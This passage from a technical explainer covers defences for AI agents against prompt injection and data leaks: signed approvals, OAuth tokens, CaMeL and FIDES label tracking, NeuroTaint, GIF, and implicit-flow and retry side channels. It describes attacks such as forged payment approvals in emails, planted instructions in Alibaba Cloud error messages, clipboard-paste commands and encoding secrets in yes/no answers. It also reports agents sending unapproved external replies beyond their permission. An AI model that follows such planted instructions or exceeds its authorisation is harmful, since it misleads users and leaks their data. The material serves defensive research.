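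An agent can also treat permission for one request as permission for another in the same message. In a further 100 scenarios, a colleague forwarded an email from an outside contact and asked the agent to do an internal task it was allowed to do, such as opening a ticket, and to send the contact a reply that nobody had approved, such as confirming a commitment to a vendor. GPT-5.2 sent the unapproved reply in 65 percent of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user added that all external communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A monitor that checks the ticket and the reply separately avoids this mistake, but it still needs a policy that covers external mail.

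### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also prove a limit on what any agent can do with a claim it can't verify. In the invoice example, there are two possible worlds:

- In world A, the finance director approved the extra work, so the assistant should pay.
- In world B, the supplier invented the approval, so it should refuse.

Let z be the evidence that the assistant has verified and u everything else it has seen, including the note. Its observation is the pair o = (z, u), and its decision rule π gives the probability of paying after each observation. Suppose that o is exactly the same in both worlds. Then the probability of paying must also be the same, p = π(o), which gives two error rates:

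- missed-attack rate, the chance of paying in world B: p
- wrongful-refusal rate, the chance of refusing in world A: 1 − p

p + (1 − p) = 1

If an assistant can't tell true approvals from false ones and pays 5 percent of the time, it would stop 95 percent of the false approvals but also refuse 95 percent of the true ones. The share of false approvals it pays and the share of true ones it refuses always add up to 100 percent, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more. If the assistant always makes the same decision, one of them is 100 percent.

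The proof doesn't depend on how the assistant reaches its decision, so it applies to a fixed rule, a person or a far more capable model. It doesn't cover cases where the observations differ between the two worlds, such as when the note doesn't match the finance director's usual way of describing work. A better model might notice such differences, but attackers try to remove them.

The theorem doesn't show that such pairs always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can fake, and a single reliable check can be enough to distinguish the two worlds. The paper's title and abstract suggest a more general limit, based on an informal argument that attackers can invent an unlimited variety of contexts while each verification method covers only some of them. That argument is persuasive for an agent that handles all of someone's correspondence, but less so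 for payments, where a company can require a particular check. The proof also assumes that people have already agreed which action is appropriate in each world.

### How certain does the assistant need to be?

The two errors rarely cost the same. Suppose that refusing a true approval costs the company €10 in late fees, and that paying a false one costs the €1,000 for work nobody ordered. Let q be the probability that the approval is false, given everything the assistant has observed. The expected losses are

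- if it pays: 1,000 × q
- if it refuses: 10 × (1 − q)

Paying is better when 1,000q < 10(1 − q), or

q < 10 ÷ 1,010 ≈ 0.99%

The assistant should therefore pay only if q, the chance of a false approval, is below about 1 percent. If it instead chooses at random, paying with probability p, its expected loss is 1,000qp + 10(1 − q)(1 − p). For a given q, this is linear in p, so choosing at random can't do better than the better of always paying and always refusing.

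A check can change the decision even if it isn't perfect. Say that 5 percent of such notes are false, which is too many for the assistant to pay on the note alone. The company adds a check that every true approval passes and that one false approval in 20 passes. Among the approvals that pass, the share of false ones is

(0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26%

Now the assistant should pay. But if fraudsters learn that such notes work, they will send more of them. With the same check, paying stops being worthwhile once about one note in six is false, so the company has to keep reviewing the rule. Larger payments also require more certainty.

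### Replacing claims with evidence

The finance director could sign her approvals digitally. Her computer would use a secret key to calculate a signature for each message, and the monitor would check it with a matching public key. The supplier doesn't have the secret key, so it can't produce a valid signature, and any change to a signed message makes the check fail. In the terms of the proof, the approval becomes part of the verified evidence z, so the monitor can distinguish the two worlds. The signature has to cover the invoice number, amount and account, because otherwise someone could reuse an old signed "approved" for a new invoice. Signing doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the finance director's computer.

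Without such checks, agents may rely on weak signs of identity. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) summarises a two-week test in which agents ran commands for people who weren't their owners and gave an unauthorised person 124 email records. In another case, an attacker impersonated someone by changing a display name. To secure nine agents at a healthcare company, Maiti added structured information about each message and labelled outside content as untrusted. If only the model uses these labels, an attacker may still cause it to ignore them. A monitor that checks a signature before releasing a payment doesn't have this weakness.

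Sometimes the sender is another program, such as the supplier's billing agent. The SPIFFE standard can give a running program its own cryptographic identity. The receiving system can then verify which program it is dealing with, but not whether someone has hijacked that program.

An agent that acts for a person also needs a way to prove that the person gave it permission. OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, does this with tokens. For the accounts assistant, it could work as follows:

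1. The owner signs in and allows the assistant to make payments of up to €5,000.
2. An authorisation server issues a signed token that contains this permission and an expiry date.
3. The assistant includes the token in each payment request.
4. The payment service checks the token before it transfers any money.

The token shows that the owner gave the assistant a general permission, not that she wants a particular payment. An assistant hijacked by a fraudster's email still has a valid token. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on someone else's behalf. Narrower tokens reduce this risk. For example, the finance director could issue one that permits a single payment of €6,000 to one account for one invoice.

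A trusted record can do the same job without a special token. The finance director enters each approval in a system that the assistant can read but not change, and the monitor looks up the invoice there before allowing payment. The note in the supplier's email then can't authorise payment. This works only if the company decides that approvals outside the system don't count, including those the director gives by phone. The assistant would sometimes delay a genuine payment, but a missing entry would always mean it must not pay.

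The record also has to be protected from tampering. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works related to recording what agents do and found little reporting of records that would reveal later changes. An agent's own activity log may therefore be poor evidence that someone approved a payment. Some claims, such as a warning that a client is about to leave, don't appear in any record, so the agent may have to ask its user about them.

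### Standards for agent identity

Most of the technology for these checks already exists, but there is no settled standard for using it with AI agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), that proposes a project to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to their agents. Many of its questions to the public are basic, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

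The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk in November. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since released a summary of them, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and lists no finished guide. The first phase will cover only agents inside an organisation. Booth and colleagues leave out external agents from untrusted sources, so that phase wouldn't help the company decide whether to trust a supplier's billing agent.

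Engineers are also working on the problem through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A July draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommends adapting existing standards rather than creating new protocols. Its authors include employees of Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta. Another July draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), combines several OAuth extensions so that a service can check the user's consent even when one agent has passed a task to another. Both drafts can still change.

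### A genuine sender without authority

Even a perfect identity check wouldn't settle what a sender is entitled to request. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a case from December in which the sender appears to have been genuine. A developer was using an AI agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which lets customers manage their rented servers. After about an hour, some of the agent's ordinary queries began to return errors with instructions for the agent. These told it to send back information that the queries didn't need, including:

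- the computer's login name and public internet address
- the email address attached to the developer's code
- the location of the project's code
- the agent's task, operating instructions and permitted tools

The developer checked the server's certificate, which a web service uses to prove its identity. It was valid for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and he found no sign that anyone had altered the traffic. He ran his tests from a single machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the problem. But on 2 December the company confirmed that it had sent such prompts. It said that frequent calls from an AI agent had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and it promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. This doesn't explain why the developer could also trigger the response with a single request. He didn't supply the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did.

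In terms of contextual integrity, the agent could verify the sender, but the condition of transfer was missing because the developer had authorised the agent to make cloud queries, not to reveal its instructions or the location of his code. An agent could easily overlook that limit, because the request came from the service it was supposed to use and arrived as an error message. Fu and colleagues had already found that coding agents are especially likely to follow instructions in error messages.

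Alibaba Cloud has a legitimate interest in preventing abuse, and services often require customers to prove who they are. It can set conditions for using its servers and refuse requests that don't meet them. But that authority doesn't cover the developer's information, which only he or his employer can agree to release.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* draws the same distinction for signed documentation and code. A restriction can be relaxed for a verified source only if the policy permits it, and the monitor must still check what the agent does next. The policy therefore needs to specify what each sender may authorise. For example, the finance director can approve a payment above €5,000, but a supplier can only request one, even if the supplier's email is correctly signed.

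## Tracking information through a language model

A rule about what each sender may authorise is useful only if the monitor can identify whose text led to a requested action. In ordinary software, an interpreter can determine from a line such as `total = price + tax` that the total needs only the labels of the price and the tax.

A language model has no such line of code to inspect. Anything it writes may depend on anything it has read, and nobody can rule out an influence by looking at the output. For now, the only safe label for the output is therefore the union of the labels of all the inputs, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out. If each label records where a value came from and who may read it, an output y based on the inputs x₁ to xₙ gets

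- sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)
- readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

The sources of y include those of every input, because y may draw on all of them. A person may see y only if they may see everything that could be in it, so y may have fewer permitted readers than any single input.

### How five sources block a harmless message

Suppose the owner asks the accounts assistant to pay the week's invoices, tell her the bank balance, and tell the company's outside bookkeeper how many invoices it paid. The bookkeeper may see the supplier register and the ledger, but not the balance. The table follows the label on everything the model writes as it reads one source after another:

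| Source the model reads | Who may read the source | Trusted? | Label on whatever the model writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| the owner's request | owner, finance director, bookkeeper | yes | trusted; all three may read it |
| the supplier register | owner, finance director, bookkeeper | yes | trusted; all three may read it |
| the ledger | owner, finance director, bookkeeper | yes | trusted; all three may read it |
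| a supplier's email | owner, finance director, bookkeeper | no | untrusted; all three may read it |
| the bank balance | owner, finance director | yes | untrusted; only the owner and finance director may read it |

After the fourth source, the monitor no longer accepts an account number from the model. After the fifth, it also refuses the message to the bookkeeper, which says only "We paid four invoices this week". The monitor can't establish from the words that this message reveals nothing about the balance, because a hijacked model could have agreed a code with an accomplice in which "four" stands for a certain range of balances.

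The order of the steps also matters. If the assistant had written to the bookkeeper before looking up the balance, the monitor would have let the message through. Because the model's output goes back into its context, labels never come off by themselves, and on a long task almost everything ends up with every label, a problem called label explosion. To avoid it, researchers either keep restricted data away from the model that chooses the actions or estimate which inputs actually affected an output.

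### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading the mail

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, takes most of the tracking out of the model and gives it back to an ordinary interpreter. As Nikolaou and colleagues explain, it builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, one that plans and one that reads untrusted text. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For a request to pay Acme's invoice, report the balance to the owner and inform the bookkeeper, the program might be:

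```
mail    = search_mail("Acme invoice")
amount  = ask_isolated_model("Find the amount due", mail, Number)
account = look_up_register("Acme")
pay(account, amount)
balance = get_balance()
send_mail(owner, balance)
send_mail(bookkeeper, "We have paid Acme's invoice.")
```

The interpreter runs these lines in order. At the second, it gives the email to the isolated model, which has no tools and can only return a value of the requested type. The planning model never receives the email or the amount. The interpreter also tags every value with the sources it came from and the readers who may receive it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities.

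| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `mail` | the supplier's email | owner, finance director, bookkeeper |
| `amount` | the supplier's email, the isolated model | owner, finance director, bookkeeper |
| `account` | the supplier register | owner, finance director, bookkeeper |
| `balance` | the bank | owner, finance director |
| the text for the bookkeeper | the owner's request | owner, finance director, bookkeeper |

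Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function on the call and the labels of its arguments. The account number comes only from the register, so it may go into the payee field. The message to the bookkeeper now goes through as well, even though the program has already fetched the balance, because the message doesn't use the balance variable. The union rule still applies inside the isolated model, so if the program asked that model to compare the email with the bank balance, the answer would carry both labels.

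An instruction hidden in the email can't add a line to the program or call a tool. It can only change the value that the isolated model returns, so an attacker could still make the assistant pay Acme €4,900 instead of €490, unless the policy checks the amount in some other way. If the planner had taken the account number from the email, the label would have shown this and the policy could have blocked the payment.

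These protections depend on a correct interpreter, correct policies and accurate labels on each tool's results. They also depend on the user's request being trustworthy and the planner understanding it. Labels on values don't by themselves stop information from leaking through the choice of which steps the program takes. The planner also has to write its program without seeing the data, which is awkward for a request such as "follow the checklist in the finance folder", where the steps are in the file.

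### FIDES: holding a value without reading it

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers also introduced in 2025, keeps the usual agent loop, so the planner can choose each step after the previous one. The system keeps a label for the planner's context and checks every tool result against it:

1. If a result would not make the label more restrictive, the planner reads it as usual.
2. If it would, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, such as `email_1`.
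3. The planner can pass `email_1` to a tool without reading it, for instance to file the message in a folder. The contents keep their label.
4. If the planner needs a fact from the email, it can put a question to an isolated model and limit the answer to a small type, such as yes or no, or one item from a fixed list.
5. If that isn't enough, the planner can open the variable. Its context then takes on the email's label, and the monitor refuses any later action that this label rules out.

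Before a tool call, the monitor checks whether the planner's context was trusted enough for the planner to choose that action, and whether each argument may go to its destination. Until the planner reads the email, its text can't influence which actions the planner chooses.

Small types are useful because "yes" can't contain an instruction to forward the ledger. A policy can accept such an answer where it would refuse free text from the same email. But an attacker may still control whether the answer is yes or no, so whoever writes the policy has to consider what each answer would trigger. Many small answers can also together carry as much information as a large one. With 34 yes-or-no answers, an attacker could specify any ten-digit account number, because 2³⁴ is greater than 10¹⁰.

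FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planner can react to what it finds and read the data if necessary. But once the planner opens a variable, the union rule applies again to everything it writes. Both systems also prevent agents from completing some legitimate tasks in benchmarks. Neither helps much when an agent has to read a dozen long documents and reason about them together, because that reasoning happens inside a model.

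### Removing an input and comparing the actions

Other researchers accept that the model will read everything and try to find out what mattered. One approach comes from the study of cause and effect. Remove or alter an input, run the model again, and see whether it acts differently. If P(a | x) is the probability of action a given all the inputs x, and x₋ᵢ is the same set with input i replaced by neutral text, the influence of input i is

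influence(i) = D( P(a | x), P(a | x₋ᵢ) )

where D measures the distance between the two distributions. Suppose the assistant pays a new account in nine runs out of ten when it has the supplier's email, and never does when the email is replaced. The email clearly influenced the payment. If replacing the ledger makes no difference, the monitor might leave the ledger's label off.

A fraudster could defeat a test that removes one input at a time by sending the new account number in two emails. Removing either one would leave the payment unchanged, so the test would wrongly conclude that neither email had affected it. Testing every combination of five sources would take 31 altered versions, and the number roughly doubles with each further source. Models also don't act the same way every time. If an email changes the action in only one run out of a hundred, ten repetitions will miss the effect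 about 90 percent of the time. The neutral text can also alter the result, since an agent that finds an empty mailbox may do something it would never do otherwise.

### NeuroTaint: tracing influence after the fact

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, combine this idea with a search for copied or reworded text. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log of a finished run. An administrator first lists the tools that may bring in outside content, called sources, and the tools whose use could do damage, called sinks. For each use of a sink, NeuroTaint looks for a link to an earlier source:

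1. It adds a random code to the text that a source returns. If the code turns up in a later tool call, the agent copied it from there.
2. It looks for sequences of characters that the source and the tool call have in common.
3. It compares their meaning. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so this can detect a paraphrase. NeuroTaint also compares the source piece by piece, because a planted sentence has little effect on the overall meaning of a long page.
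4. If it still has no link, it describes the run to a language model, with the source replaced by a placeholder such as "No relevant information found", and asks whether the agent would have made the same call anyway.

The last step is meant for implicit flows, in which a text determines what the agent does without appearing in the action. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a search result tells the agent that company rules require it to upload its findings to a certain server. The agent uploads only its own findings, but it would not have uploaded them without the search result.

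The tracing itself therefore relies on models, one to compare meanings and another to judge causes. In step 4, NeuroTaint uses the judging model to predict what the agent would have done, rather than rerunning the agent. The confidence score is the number that the judging model outputs.

Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES on TaintBench, a benchmark they built from 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half the scenarios, information from a source was supposed to reach a sink or influence its use. In the other half, the agent used both the source and the sink, but the source did not affect the action.

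| Scenarios | Number | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information flowed: flows found** | 200 | 187 | 108 |
| of these, implicit flows | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| of these, text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| **No flow: false alarms** | 200 | 16 | 106 |
| of these, ordinary use of a source and a sink | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| of these, source and action on the same topic | 14 | 14 | 9 |

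FIDES's coarse tracking produced 94 false alarms. It treated any path from source to sink as evidence that information had moved along it, so it flagged two thirds of the ordinary cases. NeuroTaint flagged only one ordinary case, but it raised a false alarm in all 14 scenarios where the source and the action merely dealt with the same topic. That could be a serious weakness in an accounts office, where almost every document is about invoices.

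The comparison is less informative about the flows that FIDES missed. A system that gives every output the labels of all its inputs should raise too many alarms but miss nothing, as long as the sources have the right labels. In four of the 20 frameworks, the FIDES version raised no alarm in any scenario, probably because it failed to recognise the tools. Those frameworks account for 40 of its 92 misses. FIDES is also designed to stop an action before it happens, whereas NeuroTaint looks for an explanation afterwards and can't recover a payment already made.

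The results also depend on the agent. In the main test, which used the small model GPT-4.1 mini, NeuroTaint found 93.5 percent of flows. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the same scenarios, it found 54.7 percent. Cai and colleagues suggest that the stronger model often refused to act, so no information reached a sink. The benchmark still counted those runs as missed flows because its answer key is based on what each scenario was designed to do, not on what happened in the run.

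### Measuring a leak in bits

NeuroTaint gives a yes-or-no answer, but many outputs reveal a little about a secret without revealing all of it. Quantitative information flow, a field that predates language models, measures how much an observer's uncertainty falls after seeing an output. For a secret S and an output O,

leak = H(S) − H(S | O)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret beforehand, in bits, and H(S | O) is the average uncertainty that remains. If n values are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ n.

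Suppose that the company's bank balance could lie in any of 16 equally likely ranges, so an outsider's uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A message that reveals whether the balance is in the upper half leaves eight ranges, or 3 bits. It has leaked 1 bit. A message that reveals only whether the balance is in the lowest range leaks much less on average:

(1/16) × log₂ 16 + (15/16) × log₂(16/15) ≈ 0.34 bits

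The answer is usually no, and the outsider learns almost nothing. But one time in 16 it is yes, and the outsider learns all 4 bits. A limit on the average leak would therefore not protect a company that most needs to hide a low balance.

With such a measure, a monitor could give an output a graded label instead of a full one, for example by recording that the message to the bookkeeper contains at most a hundredth of a bit of information about the balance. This number is hard to calculate for a language model because the formula requires the probability of every output for every possible value of the secret, and there are far too many of both.

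### GIF: measuring sensitivity inside the model

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this calculation by considering only small changes. Its method, Geometric Information Flow, takes a passage in the input, such as a sentence in an email, and a token in the output, such as part of an account number. The model represents the passage as a long list of numbers, and GIF measures how much the probabilities of the output token would shift if those numbers changed slightly at random.

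Some changes would matter much more than others. Let λᵢ be the sensitivity of the output to changes in direction i, and let τ be the size of the random changes. The score is

GIF = ½ Σᵢ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

If τλᵢ is 3, that direction adds ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, and a direction with no effect adds nothing. Calculating every λᵢ for a large model would take too long, so the software estimates their sum from a few random probes.

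In one example, an agent screens job applicants who need five years of experience. One applicant has only two, but has hidden an instruction in the CV to recommend hiring at a salary of $200,000, and the agent follows it. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow into the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 bits to the employer's criteria and 16 bits to the remaining text. These figures measure how strongly the output would react to small changes, not how much a reader of the recommendation could learn about the CV.

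Štorek and colleagues proved in Lean that GIF doesn't underestimate the flow, apart from an error that becomes negligible as τ approaches zero. The proof covers only tiny changes to the numbers that represent one particular prompt, so it gives no bound for an attacker who writes a different sentence. Similarly, a score of zero means that small changes to a passage would have no effect, but deleting the whole passage might still change what the agent does.

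The researchers used three existing benchmarks and six open models to test how well GIF separated runs that broke a security or privacy rule from runs that didn't. They gave the scoring software the locations of the planted instructions or private data. On average, GIF separated the runs better than GPT-5.5 did when prompted to pick out the influential text, and it cost about $16 per model tested, compared with $148 for GPT-5.5. GIF also found a flow that a benchmark had missed. An agent had sent an email to the attacker's address, but the benchmark recorded a failed attack because the email had the wrong contents. GIF estimated that 31 percent of the information behind the address came from the planted text.

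GIF needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer for their main models. It may be possible to use a small open model for the analysis instead. Štorek and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyse the runs of one with 120 billion, and a combined measure of detection accuracy changed by at most 0.7 percentage points. But the proof then applies to the small model, not to the one that took the action.

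A large flow isn't necessarily harmful, either, since a genuine invoice should determine how much the assistant pays. In the full version of the system, GIF therefore marks the most influential passages and a language model decides whether to allow the action. This helped weaker models judge long runs, but the final decision again depends on a model that an attacker may be able to fool.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes, as a direction for research, working out the procedure a language model follows and tracking labels through it as if it were a program. This would require a description of that procedure that matches the model closely enough to rely on.

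### Probabilities in place of hard labels

Sometimes the uncertainty is about the data itself. A company's software for detecting personal information in files may be right most of the time, but not always. A conventional monitor has to turn each of the software's estimates into a yes or a no, which discards the probability. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two messages that have a 45 and a 25 percent chance of containing secret material. A monitor with a cut-off of 50 percent would treat both as harmless, even though the chance that at least one contains a secret could be as high as 70 percent.

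Their monitor keeps the probabilities and calculates the highest risk that is consistent with them. In another example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends everything to an outside company. File A has a 90 percent chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20 percent chance, and the removal tool fails 10 percent of the time. The calculation has two steps:

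- Sensitive data from A survives only if A is sensitive and the tool fails, which has a probability of at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1.
- The combined file is sensitive if data from A survives or B is sensitive, which has a probability of at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

If the researchers had assumed that these events were independent, they would have calculated 0.09 for the first step and 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272 for the second. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30 percent or more would then have allowed the transfer. Assuming independence is dangerous here because the same weakness often causes several failures. If a removal tool misses a phone number once, it will probably miss the same number again, so running it twice doesn't reduce a 10 percent risk to 1 percent.

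Solko-Breslin and colleagues' 30 percent is the chance that the file contains something sensitive, however much or little. As they point out, this isn't quantitative information flow.

To make the calculation fast enough, the researchers use an approximation that can overestimate the risk but never underestimate it. On two sets of recorded agent runs, it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average and blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit. With the limit set at 20 percent, a method that assumed independence missed 40 percent of such runs in one of the sets. The researchers assigned the probabilities at random, so the test shows that the arithmetic works but doesn't show whether the risks match those in a real company.

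The bound has two practical weaknesses. Over a long run it tends towards 100 percent, which is a form of label explosion. For example, if an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5 percent chance of being sensitive, the bound is already 100 percent. The method also assumes that attackers can't make the detectors fail more often. That may be reasonable for a company's own files, but not for text that an attacker has written. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks got past similar detectors, designed to find injected text, with success rates of 71 percent or more.

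### Should an estimate be allowed to remove a label?

With correct labels, the union rule blocks some harmless actions but never overlooks an influence that passed through the model. Estimates are far more precise, but they can err in either direction, and an attacker can search for the cases they miss. NeuroTaint missed three of 40 implicit flows, which might be acceptable in an audit. That miss rate would be less acceptable if NeuroTaint were the only safeguard on a payment, because a fraudster who found one such case could exploit it repeatedly.

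How a company uses an estimate therefore matters as much as its accuracy. If NeuroTaint or GIF only adds warnings or helps someone decide which log entries to read first, a mistake leaves the existing protection in place. If the company uses the estimate to remove a label, it is declassifying or endorsing the data, and a mistake opens a path that the monitor had closed. The company could accept that risk for the bookkeeper's message, where an error would reveal little, but keep strict labels on the payee field.

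The strict approach also offers no protection if people switch it off, as they tend to do with a control that blocks two thirds of ordinary work. CaMeL and FIDES are attractive because they reduce false alarms without guessing, but this works only for tasks that divide neatly into planning and reading.

### What should carry a label?

Both strict tracking and estimates need someone to decide how much text shares a label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* regards this as an open problem, because nothing in a stream of tokens shows where one source ends and another begins. In practice, developers can use boundaries that other software already keeps:

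| Unit | Where the boundary comes from | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| file | the file system | a ledger may contain payment descriptions that strangers wrote |
| message | the mail system, or the agent's record of tool results | a forwarded email contains someone else's text |
| web origin | the address the browser loaded | a shop's page also shows its customers' reviews |
| token | the software that assembles the model's input | that software still has to know who wrote each part |

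Suppose the finance director forwards a supplier's email and adds "please pay this". If the whole message gets her label, the supplier's text becomes trusted, but if it gets the supplier's label, the assistant can't act on her request. Labeling the two parts separately would solve this, but the software can't rely on the words "forwarded message" to find where the supplier's text begins, because a fraudster can type those words too.

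Labeling smaller units of data also helps only while the data stays outside a model. CaMeL's interpreter can take one field from a record and keep that field's label. If a model reads the whole record, the union rule merges the labels of all its fields.

### Who assigns the first label?

Every method in this section relies on labels it can't check. Usually a developer or administrator decides that incoming mail is untrusted and the supplier register is trusted, and the software applies that decision to whatever its tools return. Štorek and colleagues assign their labels by rules of thumb and leave better methods to future work. A labeling error carries through to every later step. In ten of the TaintBench scenarios, the attacker's content arrived through a source that counted as trusted or had no label, and FIDES detected only one of these flows.

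Text can also lose its label on the way to the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. A web page contained instructions to click a button, which secretly copied a command to the clipboard, and then to open a terminal and paste. The command came from a stranger's website, but a clipboard ordinarily passes on text without recording its origin.

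The same thing happens when a person pastes in the text. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and so does Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of it. If the owner copies a supplier's email into the chat and writes "deal with this", the fraudster's words reach the planning model as part of her request. The planner may write a program that pays the new account, and the interpreter will label the account number as coming from her. If it does, the attack succeeds even though every component worked as designed.

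A chat window could reduce this risk by storing pasted text as a separate, untrusted value and showing the planner only its name, as FIDES does with emails. The owner would then have to confirm any instruction in the text that she wanted the assistant to follow. This wouldn't help if she read the new account number in the email and typed it in herself, because the software couldn't detect that it came from a stranger.

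## Finding leaks that label tracking misses

A secret can leak even when every source is labeled correctly, because an outsider can also learn from what the assistant does or doesn't do. Suppose that each Friday the accounts assistant writes "all invoices paid" to the outside bookkeeper if the bank balance is above €10,000, and otherwise sends nothing. No message contains the balance, but the bookkeeper can tell that money is short when no message arrives.

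This is an implicit flow, in which information leaks through which steps run. *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis* (Russo and Sabelfeld, 2010) contrasts it with an explicit flow, which copies the data. The line `public = secret` is explicit, while `if secret: public = 1` is implicit because it copies no secret data, but whether it sets `public` to 1 depends on `secret`.

### What it means for nothing to leak

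Computer scientists have a strict definition of a system that leaks nothing, called noninterference. Run the system twice with the same public inputs but different secrets. If an outsider sees the same thing both times, whichever secrets were chosen, the system satisfies noninterference:

out(p, s₁) = out(p, s₂) for all p, s₁ and s₂

Here p is the public input, s₁ and s₂ are two values of the secret, and out is everything the outsider can see. The assistant fails this test because it sends the bookkeeper a message when the balance is €11,000 but not when it is €9,000. The same definition works for trust if a stranger's email replaces the secret and the payee's account number replaces the outsider's view. It then requires that no change to the email can change who gets paid.

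An interpreter can catch the simplest implicit flows by labelling decisions as well as data. If a condition depends on the balance, everything the program does in the branch that follows takes on the balance's label, so the monitor blocks the message to the bookkeeper. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL has a strict mode that tracks decisions this way.

### A secret revealed by a step that never ran

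Labelling decisions isn't enough. In the following program, x is secret, while y and z start out public:

```
y = true
z = true
if x: y = false
if y: z = false
```

A monitor that raises a variable's label whenever a secret branch changes it would record this:

| | x is true | x is false |
|---|---|---|
| after line 3 | y is false and secret | y is still true and public |
| after line 4 | z is still true and public | z is false and public |

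In both cases z ends up equal to x and still has a public label. When x is false, the program skips the assignment in line 3. The monitor only updates labels for steps that run, so y's label doesn't change. But y is still true, which reveals that x was false, and line 4 passes this information on to z.

Fenton described this problem in 1974, and Denning rewrote his example as ordinary code. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found the same pattern in CaMeL. Its interpreter refuses to send an email inside a branch that depends on a secret. But when such a branch would change a variable, the interpreter raises that variable's label only if the program takes the branch. The paper also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value trusted.

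An attacker who controls only incoming mail can't write CaMeL's program, so the skipped assignment is hard to exploit from outside. The planning model would have to produce the pattern itself, by accident or because something else had compromised it. The flaw still matters if the rules are supposed to hold whatever the model does. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who extended CaMeL to several agents in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, accept the criticism and say their version inherits the flaw.

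One remedy is to stop the program as soon as it tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) shows that this also stops harmless programs. Its example sets y to true, changes it to false if the secret x is true, and then sets it back to true either way. Because y always ends up true, it reveals nothing about x. The paper proposes a gentler rule, which marks the variable as partly leaked and stops the program only if it later uses the variable in a sensitive operation, such as a condition.

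| When a secret branch changes a public variable, the monitor | Four-line program, x true | Harmless program, x true |
|---|---|---|
| raises the label and continues | finishes, and z reveals x | finishes |
| stops the program at once | stops at line 3 | stops |
| marks the variable as partly leaked | stops at line 4 | finishes |

Under the second and third rules, the four-line program stops early only when x is true. When x is false it finishes as before, so anyone who can tell whether the program finished still learns x.

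### Retries, errors and timing

A single leak of this kind reveals at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Many security proofs allow a leak that small, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL can repeat it. When the monitor blocks a program or an error stops it, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter calls the planning model to write a new one. The loop carries no labels, so the new program starts without any from the last attempt, even though it depends on how that attempt ended. If a secret determines whether the monitor blocks a program, each attempt can reveal another bit of that secret.

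A well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities. To identify one value among a million, such as a six-digit code, an attacker needs k answers, where k is the smallest number for which 2ᵏ ≥ 1,000,000:

- 2¹⁹ = 524,288, which is too few
- 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, which is enough

Twenty retries are therefore enough. A limit of five would still leave about 31,000 possible codes, so limiting retries protects long secrets fairly well. But it doesn't protect a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the company can pay its debts this month.

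CaMeL censors the error messages that it returns to the planning model, which reduces the leak but comes with no formal guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version doesn't retry at all. Garby and colleagues' agent tests and corrects its program on simulated data, where there is nothing real to leak, before running it on the real account. This also avoids repeating a payment because a later line of the program failed.

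The retry loop is an example of a side channel, a route by which information escapes through something that nobody intended as an output. CaMeL's designers had already described others in their own system, which *PolicySniff* summarises:

- **Outside requests.** If a program contacts a website only when a secret condition holds, whoever runs the site learns the answer from whether the request arrives.
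- **Errors.** If a secret value causes an error, the program may skip a later step that an outsider would have noticed.
- **Timing.** If a program takes longer for one secret value than for another, a clock reveals which it was.

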